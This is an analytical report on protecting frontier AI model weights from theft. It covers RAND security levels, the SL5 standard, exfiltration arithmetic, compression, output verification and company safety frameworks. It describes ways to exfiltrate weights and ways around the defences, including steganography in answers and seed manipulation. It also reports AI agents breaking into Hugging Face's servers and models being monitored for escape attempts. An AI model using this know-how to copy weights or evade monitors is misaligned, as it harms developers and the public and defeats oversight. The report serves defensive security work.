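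- It would stop relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and enforce its rules with specialised hardware. This could mean reorganising its data centres.
- It would isolate the stored weights, use confidential computing, and put physical limits on how quickly data can leave.
- It would ban unauthorised devices, occasionally test the integrity of employees, and vet investors and other people with influence.
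- Its security team would need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies and the ability to find zero-days itself.
- It would have four independent layers of protection instead of two.

The company would also have to give its security team the authority to refuse compromises on security that other managers want. For a company racing its rivals, this may be harder than buying new hardware.

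### What SL5 would require

In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. Off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some SL5 measures still had to be developed, although RAND left out any that needed novel research or might prove infeasible.

At SL5 the weights would stay on a completely isolated network except when serving customers. Nobody could enter the area unsupervised. Engineers could not connect an outside device to the network even to fix a critical fault, because security would take priority over keeping the system running. The company would have eight independent layers of protection and would protect its executives and key staff in person. RAND expected a company would probably need help from the national security community to do all this.

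The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning this outline into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a preliminary version, numbered 0.1. The group wants frontier companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and to have that option by 2028 or 2029. The document's contributor list includes OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but being listed does not imply endorsement.

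The standard protects more than RAND's original scale did. It covers research and software that could help an adversary build similar models, and the data going into a model and the answers coming out. It also aims to prevent sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that an AI model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, but they leave measures specific to that threat for later versions.

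They have in mind mainly a company that is close to fully automating its AI research. They expect such a company to get more and more of a model's value from using it internally rather than from selling access. The network they describe has no outside connection and no public-facing parts, so it is mostly a plan for protecting internal models. A company would need some other arrangement for models that serve customers.

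Within this network, the weights sit in smaller isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, each of which must fit inside a single facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Researchers can experiment more freely on the rest of the network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined environments.

### Building on government security rules

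Thiergart and colleagues wrote their requirements as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so companies don't have to learn a new system of rules. An overlay repeats a control from the catalogue, fills in the parts that NIST leaves open and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control requires entrances with two sets of interlocking doors, which stop people from slipping in behind someone else, but each organisation can choose where to put them. The SL5 overlay requires them at every entrance and exit of the secure zones.

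Version 0.1 is a partial overlay. It covers measures that take a long time to prepare and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions, which will build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6 requirements. A company that followed all of version 0.1 would therefore still fall short of SL5. The measures in version 0.1 fall into four main groups.

Work on the buildings has to start early because much of their protection is part of the structure. The secure zones follow the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, generally no windows, and shielding to keep electromagnetic signals inside. No wireless devices are allowed. A company can't easily add all this to a data centre that is already running.

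AI chips take years to design, and their makers have to include security features before manufacturing begins. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can deny their host computer access, encrypt the data they exchange with each other, reject unsigned code and resist tampering. Current chips don't meet all of these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected part of the host computer's processor for some of their security, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to stop physical attacks.

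Companies also have to know where their hardware comes from. They would keep an inventory of suppliers, inspect components for tampering and counterfeits, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Where possible, they would use several suppliers, so that one compromised firm could not undermine the whole system. Connections between sites, for example, would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers.

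Staff would fall into five tiers by level of access, with background checks and monitoring at every tier. Only people in the top tier could enter the secure zones without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The checks follow the US government's security clearance form but use only information that a private employer can lawfully obtain. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may not be enough against a state, and that companies may need the government's help.

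They also admit that parts of the plan depend on unsolved research. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has manipulated to sabotage a model. They require companies to keep outside data separate until it has been screened, and to invest in better detection, but they don't claim this solves the problem.

### Nevo's proposal for a national effort

Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies won't reach SL5 on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if somebody steals or tampers with its model, and it may fall behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. He wants the US government to lead a two-to-three-year programme, coordinated by the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

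The programme would cover five areas:

- Software: the NSA would help companies check their code for weaknesses, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure code and prove mathematically that programs behave as intended.
- Hardware: the government would share some of its anti-tampering technology, fund research on secure chips and map the supply chains for AI components.
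- Staff: government agencies would develop better screening for people with sensitive access, which might require changes to employment law.
- Facilities: the government would test small, secure data centres before building full-scale ones.
- Operations: the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would stage realistic attacks on important AI systems every three months, and intelligence agencies would share information about threats.

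The pilot data centres would run trained models but not train new ones from scratch. In an emergency, they could also house a model that proved, after training, more dangerous than its developer expected. The full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

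Nevo's case for government involvement is strong where only a government has the necessary knowledge or legal powers, as with intelligence about foreign spies. It is less clear that the government has to own the data centres. He argues that a highly secure data centre is unlikely to be built without government support, but the government could instead pay companies to build their own. Government ownership would give the state much more access to the strongest AI models, which some people would see as a danger in itself.

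### Can any system in use keep out a state?

Some of the experts whom RAND interviewed thought that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Past breaches lend this view some support. American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft all suffered serious ones despite investing heavily in security. The experts gave OC5 attackers a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting digital access even to a network disconnected from the internet, although they assumed that the victim's other protections were ordinary.

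"Securing AI Model Weights" defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" the relevant attacks, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". SL5 therefore does not guarantee that a state would be kept out, and a single successful theft would not contradict its definition.

The modest wording makes SL5 easier to defend as a concept but less reassuring as a goal. If an SL5 system stopped nine out of ten top-priority operations, three separate operations would still have a 27 per cent chance of at least one success. The company couldn't make up for that theft by replacing what was taken, as it could with money or equipment, because the thief would still have copies of the model.

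The objection is strongest for models that serve the public, because every customer's request has to reach the weights. RAND itself judged in 2024 that it was not feasible to protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a possible compromise, a design for SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design separates the parts of the system, uses links that carry data in only one direction, and relies on components with mathematical proofs of correctness. These facilities would have limited connectivity, and operators couldn't readily change the software.

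An internal model is easier to protect because its developer can keep it on an isolated network. But people still have to use it, and every answer that leaves the network could be used to smuggle something out. SL5 could make theft much slower and more expensive and reduce the number of states capable of it, which would be worthwhile even if a few could still succeed.

### Following the rules and resisting attacks

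A security level can refer either to the attacker that a system should stop, which defines the level, or to the accompanying list of measures that a company can check off. Experts expect a company that follows the list to stop that attacker, but no experiment has established this. For example, an insider-threat programme could satisfy an auditor but still miss a spy.

Companies also have an incentive to replace an expensive measure with a cheaper one and call it equivalent. An otherwise isolated network with one connection to the office, added for convenience, may look almost the same in a written description as a fully isolated network, but that connection could give an attacker a way in.

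RAND anticipated part of this problem. It told security teams to use its lists to inform their judgement rather than replace it, and said the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The lists also include tests of how well a company's defences resist attack. SL3 requires a well-funded team of outside experts to attack them, and SL4 requires attempts to extract the weights.

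These tests are more useful at the lower levels. A company can hire people with roughly the skills and budget of an OC3 gang, but it can't hire a thousand specialists with secret techniques and a billion-dollar budget. The quarterly attacks by government agencies that Nevo proposes would come closer to that threat, because those agencies have methods that commercial testers can't reproduce. Even so, passing such a test would show only that the company could resist that team on that occasion.

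Who should check compliance is also unresolved. Under version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, a company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The standard mainly supplies security requirements, but a separate RAND study of sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care concluded that an effective compliance regime also needs capable leadership, verification and enforcement.

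### The cost to research

RAND accepted that SL4 would sacrifice significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL4 and SL5, the experts argued most about measures that would interfere with productivity, collaboration and company culture, and estimates of both the drawbacks and the benefits of these measures varied widely.

Under the SL5 standard, researchers could not try out code interactively next to the weights, and would have to wait for testing and approval. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this could make it impossible to train a model across several distant data centres, or at least force companies to do so very differently.

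Better tools can reduce what a company loses by restricting direct access to the weights. If researchers can do most of their work through a restricted program, fewer of them need that access. Thiergart and colleagues also apply the strictest rules only inside the enclaves, so that people can work faster elsewhere on the network.

Nevo instead proposes what he calls optionality, in which the government and companies would develop the tools for SL5 now but wouldn't have to use all of them until a model became important enough to national security. He argues that this preparation would not in itself slow AI development and would avoid a wait of several years once the need became urgent.

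Optionality postpones the burden of strict security but does not remove it. The competition that discourages companies from investing in security now would also discourage them from switching to SL5 later, unless their rivals did the same or the government required it. If a company waited until it had a dangerous model and then took six months to tighten its security, thieves could steal the model during that time. The option is much more useful if the company forecasts what the model will be able to do and decides before training is finished whether to switch.

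### Attackers who use AI

RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024 by numbers of people, time and money. AI could make these figures misleading by letting a few people do the work of many. If AI agents made a lone OC2 hacker ten times as productive, several weeks of that hacker's work would roughly equal several weeks of work by ten professionals. That is not far below OC3, which assumes ten professionals working for several months. A company that had prepared only for OC2 would then be badly protected, even though its defences had not weakened.

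This is no longer purely hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. He also worries that they will adopt new tools faster than defenders, who often need evaluations and approvals before they can change important systems.

The attacker classes can remain useful even if AI tools make their names less accurate. Nevo and colleagues define OC3 as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals, and say this definition takes precedence over the label "cybercrime syndicates". One person with very good AI tools could therefore count as an OC3 attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept five attacker classes when they adapted the framework in 2026.

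The estimates of what each class can do are more likely to be out of date. Nevo and colleagues judged what was feasible at the time and marked seven of the 38 attacks as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. They did not mark the discovery of new software flaws, which now looks like an important omission. The experts would need to score the attacks again before anyone could be confident that the 2024 measures still stop the attackers they were meant to stop.

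AI probably narrows the gap between amateurs and criminal syndicates more than the gap between syndicates and states. A state can legally protect its hackers, access communication networks and place people inside a company, and a better AI model gives criminals none of these advantages. States can also use AI, probably on more computers than criminals have. As AI improves, a company may therefore have to move up a level to keep the same degree of protection, and a company already at SL5 would have no higher level to move to.

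## Slowing and detecting the removal of weights

Because a frontier model's weights are so large, a company can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. Even a thief who has already broken in then needs a long time to copy them out. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing data. It said its security systems could block suspicious traffic, but that the limits were not yet low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult. Anthropic designed these protections against attackers other than states.

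### How long copying takes

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

time in days = number of parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ covert outflow in bytes per day

Parameters are the individual weights. The covert outflow is the amount of stolen data the thief can send out each day without being noticed. It is normally less than the company's limit on outgoing data, because legitimate traffic needs part of that limit and customers would complain if a thief used all of it.

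Suppose a model has one trillion parameters of two bytes each, so its weights occupy 2,000 gigabytes. A thief who can smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day would need 200 days to copy them. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real company.

Whether 200 days is long enough depends on how well the company detects intruders. If it has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief has about a 13 per cent chance of finishing. If the daily chance is 0.1 per cent, the thief's chance rises to 82 per cent. The stolen model would also have lost some value by then. But RAND's OC4 attackers can spend a year on one operation, so a state might be willing to wait.

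### What compression does to the calculation

The thief can compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a thief could compress them well over 16-fold and then retrain the model to recover most of its performance. If 16-fold compression worked in the example above, it would cut the 200 days to about 12. With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of success would rise from 13 to 88 per cent.

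Brown and colleagues measure compression from 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, as in the example. Companies often run models at one byte per parameter or less. At one byte, copying the weights uncompressed would take 100 days, but the compressed file would be no smaller than in the two-byte case, so the thief would still need about 12 days.

In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to 1.15 bits per parameter. This is about 14-fold compression, slightly short of the headline figure. After retraining, the model scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 per cent originally. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. The retraining used about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training, so a thief could easily do it. At about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4 per cent.

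The score of a larger model, Qwen2-7B, dropped much more, from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent at about 7-fold compression and to 48.5 per cent at about 11-fold. Brown and colleagues retrained it on only a twentieth as much text, so a thief who used more text might do better.

They also suggest that larger models are easier to compress, perhaps 160-fold for a model with 70 billion parameters. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test how well the compressed model worked. It is unclear how much ability a frontier model would lose, especially on long tasks, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

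Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft from a company with about 100 million daily users. They assumed that the thief controls 200,000 accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. The stolen model has 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. With these assumptions and 32-fold compression, which Brown and colleagues chose as an extreme case, the formula gives the times below.

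| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 190 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding a single image a day to the servers' output helps a thief more than compressing the weights 32-fold. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest producing images, voice and video on separate servers, so that the servers holding the language model need to send out only a small amount of data.

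By the same arithmetic, the weights of an internal model would take longer to steal. Suppose the model's only users are a thousand employees, who each take ten pages of text a day out of the protected network. That is about 30 megabytes a day in total. Even if every page consisted entirely of stolen data, the 2,000 gigabytes in the first example would take about 180 years to leave, or 11 years with 16-fold compression. Real research involves far more traffic, because staff run AI agents and move checkpoints between computers. Removing the weights would be this slow only if the company kept that traffic inside the network.

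Besides limits on data transfers, Brown and colleagues considered traffic monitoring, secure hardware and three changes to the weights themselves:

- Training the model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.
- Regularly transforming the weights, without changing what the model does, is meant to stop a thief from joining pieces stolen at different times. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo the transformation mathematically.
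- A forensic watermark hides a record in the weights of when and where the company stored that copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived a short period of further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

They consider the watermark the most promising of the three because it is cheap and fairly robust. It can help a company trace a stolen model, but only after the theft.

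### Checking the model's answers

A company that serves customers has to send them the model's answers, and a thief who controls the server can hide data in those answers. For example, the thief could make the model write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. Hiding information in something that looks innocent is called steganography. Filters that look for strange text can miss it because the answers still read naturally.

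*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, November 2025) proposes catching such a thief by repeating the model's calculations. A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software chooses among them using a random number derived from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same weights, prompt and seed can therefore repeat the process and get almost exactly the same answer. If a thief has changed "big" to "large", the two answers will usually differ.

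The check has three steps:

1. A trusted system records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server picks a random sample of the answers and repeats the calculations with a trusted copy of the model.
3. That server estimates how likely an honest run was to produce each token, and flags the unlikely ones for the security team.

The last step uses likelihoods because runs with no hidden data also differ slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can vary with the order of addition, which can depend on how busy the computers are. In the experiments, only about 2 per cent of tokens had more than one plausible choice, so a thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide the data in those tokens.

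Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. They calculated the most data that a thief could hide, by any method, in tokens the check would accept. For the largest model, this was less than 0.5 per cent of what the output could otherwise carry, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

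That comparison assumes the thief could otherwise use the whole output. A thief who already had to make the text look natural would have less capacity to lose, so the check would slow the theft by a smaller factor. Compressing the model's weights would also help the thief. If they were stored at 16 bits each and shrank 16-fold, the 200 days would again become about 12.

The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 per cent in the abstract and as 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. For every million honest tokens checked, the first rate means fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second means about 100. A security team could not investigate 10,000 flagged tokens one by one and would have to look for patterns across users or machines.

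The chance of catching a thief depends on how many answers the company checks and how much data the thief hides in each, so the paper does not report a single detection rate. If 1 per cent of answers contain stolen data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. The check could still miss that answer if the thief used only tokens that an honest run might have produced.

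Checking an answer takes less computing power than writing it because the server can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues say checking is typically 3 to 10 times faster. At that rate, checking 1 per cent of the answers would add roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent to the computing needed to write all the answers. This estimate leaves out the cost of building an isolated server and investigating alarms.

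The method fails if the thief controls the checking server, alters the records or knows which answers the company will check. It also fails if the thief can influence the seeds, because the thief could then try one seed after another until a correctly generated answer happened to contain the right hidden message, and the check would not detect it.

A thief who controlled 10,000 servers might also finish before anyone responded to an alarm, by sending a small part of the weights from each server. A company could prevent this by holding answers back until they passed the check, but customers would wait longer. Rinberg and colleagues present the method as one part of a larger defence, mainly for moving from SL3 to SL4.

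### Hardware that seals the weights

A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, is meant to protect them at that point by running the model inside a part of the chip that the rest of the computer can't read. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a research agenda that covers this technology and a more ambitious device, the secure weight module.

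Intel, AMD and NVIDIA already make chips with protected areas for confidential computing, and Amazon offers a similar service in its cloud. The hardware can also provide cryptographic evidence of which program is running, so a company can release the decryption key only to approved code. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use the technology in services for customers.

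Gekker and colleagues call the gap between demonstrations and working services substantial. Companies have to manage large numbers of keys, and they have to monitor systems and investigate incidents without seeing what the systems contain. Different chips also lack a common way to prove that they are secure. Most current work covers finished models that answer questions, but training checkpoints are just as sensitive, which leaves a weakness for unreleased models.

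Today's protected areas weren't built to withstand a sustained attack by a highly capable state. They depend on dozens of other components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights.

The secure weight module, which nobody has built, would store the weights and run the model inside a single tamper-resistant device. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request. Companies already use sealed devices to protect cryptographic keys, but those contain fairly simple chips. A secure weight module would need a powerful AI processor inside the seal. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 per cent.

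They expect the complete module to be several years away from practical use. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states would alone take 18 months to four years. Even a perfect seal would not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

The experts consulted for the agenda ranked confidential computing fourth and the secure weight module eighth in importance among possible security priorities. Neither made their list of the ten most cost-effective measures, which also accounts for how hard each is to implement and how much others are already doing.

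### Ways around these defences

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. The 2,000 gigabytes in the first example would fit on a portable drive, and a copy compressed 16-fold would fit on a USB stick. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both exclude physical theft from their calculations. Sealed hardware would help only if the company kept no unprotected copies elsewhere.

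A thief who finds an encrypted backup elsewhere only needs to get the decryption key out of the main system, and the key is too small for any practical limit on outgoing data to delay. Algorithmic insights can be almost as small. If a developer's account has permission to copy a whole checkpoint to outside storage, a thief using that account would not need to hide anything in the model's answers.

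An administrator with the right permissions could raise the limit, exempt a destination from it or turn off the records. Gekker and colleagues propose network systems that are mathematically proven not to send out more than a set amount of data. They disclose that one of them co-founded a company that could benefit from wider use of such proofs. A proof could rule out some software flaws, but it would not stop an authorised person from choosing a higher limit. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights. A similar rule for changing the limits would stop an administrator acting alone, as long as that administrator could not change the rule.

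## What the companies promise and where their security has failed

Frontier developers describe how they protect their models in public safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. In the versions compared here, none of the five large developers promises that its current security will keep a determined government away from its model weights.

Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers what the company considers the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company complies with California and European Union law. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe frameworks from 2025. Those companies have released much stronger models since, and later versions of their frameworks may differ.

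| Company | What triggers stronger security | Attackers covered and excluded | When the duty starts | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons; higher thresholds for novel weapons and automated research | Covers criminals and most other non-state attackers; excludes states that target the company, and sophisticated insiders | No single starting point; the company keeps its existing protections in place | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer; outside reviewers in some cases |
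| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Covers "external and internal adversaries"; names no class of attacker and excludes none | During development | An internal advisory group, with the final decision left to the chief executive; outside security auditors |
| Google DeepMind | Set capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Recommends RAND's SL2 for most levels, SL3 for accelerating AI research and SL4 for automating it | When a model reaches a level | Internal governance bodies |
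| Meta | "High" or "Critical" risk of catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological harm | Mentions hacking and exfiltration but no class of attacker | During development | Senior management |
| xAI | None; describes its security as already in place | Covers a "motivated non-state actor", which leaves out states | Not tied to a stage | Staff responsible for each risk |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use RAND's security levels in their recommendations for the whole industry, but neither promises to reach a given level on its own. OpenAI instead lists practices, such as strict limits on access and regular audits, but outsiders can't tell from the list which attackers OpenAI expects these practices to stop.

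### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale. The third level has a deployment standard, which makes a model harder to misuse, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company prepared both standards before it had a model that clearly needed them. Anthropic first applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

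Anthropic aimed the security standard at attackers such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It excluded states that target the company specifically, and a few non-state groups with similar resources.

The exclusion of insiders is more contentious. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the standard at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. An engineer with deep access who decided to sell the weights could now fall outside the standard, even if no state was involved.

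Anthropic called this a minor revision. It narrowed the company's promise about a week before the release of Opus 4, when the company would have to keep it. The change removed a realistic threat from the promise, though a modest promise that a company can meet has some value. The experts RAND consulted estimated that a criminal group would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of bribing an employee at an ordinary technology company.

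Anthropic's defences do include measures against insiders. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which it already had:

- Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason, using a hardware key and obtaining approval.
- Researchers would work through tools that gave them no direct access to the weights.
- Company computers would run only approved software.
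- Fake model weights would act as bait, so that anyone who touched them would set off an alarm.
- Specialists would search the offices for listening devices.

The first two would hinder a dishonest engineer. The exclusion means only that Anthropic does not claim they would be enough.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3 because they share a number. RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop insiders, including the kind that Anthropic excludes from ASL-3, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

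### What version 3 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. These are the entries in version 3.4 that bear most on security:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
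| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Ambitious research on security, and records of all critical AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on even the most privileged insiders |

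The revision's main effect on security is the gap between the last two columns. If a model crossed the second or third threshold, Anthropic could follow its policy without reaching the level of security it recommends.

The third threshold is high. Anthropic would have to find either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress, meaning two years' progress in one. If developers normally improve their effective computing power ninefold in a year, at the doubled pace they would improve it 81-fold.

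Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It says the developer that paused might also lose its ability to do useful safety research.

For the theft of weights, this argument is strongest when a company has an unreleased model that nobody else can match, because that is when better security does most to reduce the risk to the world. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and a thief has a 20 per cent chance of stealing each, independently. The chance of at least one theft is about 49 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 37 per cent, because the thief can still target the other two. If that company is the only one with such a model, the same improvement cuts the overall chance from 20 per cent to 2 per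 cent.

Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises to delay development and deployment if it has a model that has crossed, or is about to cross, the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise does not cover a model that is far ahead in another area, such as hacking, but falls short of the research threshold. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it makes no commitment to do so that outsiders could hold it to.

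OpenAI has a narrower clause of the same kind, which lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic now puts its detailed security goals in a separate roadmap. It describes them as public goals it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, the most ambitious part of the plan, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It is easy to verify that a project has started, but the project doesn't make the model weights safer until it produces results.

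Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final judgement on risk. The company must obtain an outside review only when its report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also demand one. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its security works.

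### OpenAI's rules for High and Critical models

OpenAI requires stronger security when a model reaches "High" capability in one of three areas. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches that level if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws. The security requirement applies during development, while most protections against misuse aren't required until release.

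The required practices include several layers of defence, strict limits on who can access the weights, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. OpenAI adds in its governance framework that it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit and requires several people to approve access, but it doesn't mention protecting the weights while the model is running. OpenAI has audits and certification under two widely used standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These are useful evidence of orderly security management, but neither shows whether a company could withstand an attack by an intelligence agency.

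The governance framework also has a gap for internal models. Its risk assessment procedures apply to models that OpenAI releases, but to internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI protects the weights of its internal models, but does not promise in the framework to assess everything that someone could do with them.

"Critical" is the higher threshold. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems from a general instruction. At that point, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI did not have such a standard, but expected to revise the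 framework before any model reached the threshold.

### The conditions on work with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the rule in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI imposed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

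OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra work met the new requirements and continued, but a significant number of jobs remained paused.

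OpenAI redesigned its research network so that a break-in at one point would not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards.

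OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they should pause the work. The two steps can take an hour, which is short compared with the days or months a thief may need to copy a large model through a restricted connection, but long if an agent is attacking someone else's computers or if the stolen item is a password or a short piece of code.

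OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. That helps explain why a company might leave some work unmonitored, as OpenAI acknowledged it had done. Before August, it concentrated on monitoring the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the safeguards on the company's released products would probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, OpenAI had been running unreleased models with weaker safeguards than the models it sold.

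It restarted the large training run on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place. On September 1 it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. In its favour, it acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, announced stricter controls at once and stopped the work that did not meet them. But the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and some Astra training continued while the company was still introducing its new requirements. OpenAI had also said it expected to revise the framework beforehand, and had not done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

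The rule requires OpenAI to specify a standard but lets OpenAI decide whether that standard is good enough. The August announcements describe many measures but do not name an attacker the measures are meant to stop. Most of these are designed to keep a model from escaping. Network isolation also helps against thieves, but the announcements give little detail on how protection of the weights themselves changed.

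Anthropic took some similar steps that summer. It reported on August 31 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, in clusters that are themselves cut off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out, which tests the barriers against attackers as capable as the models being contained. OpenAI now also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

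### Who checks OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI brings in outside experts when it decides their help is warranted.

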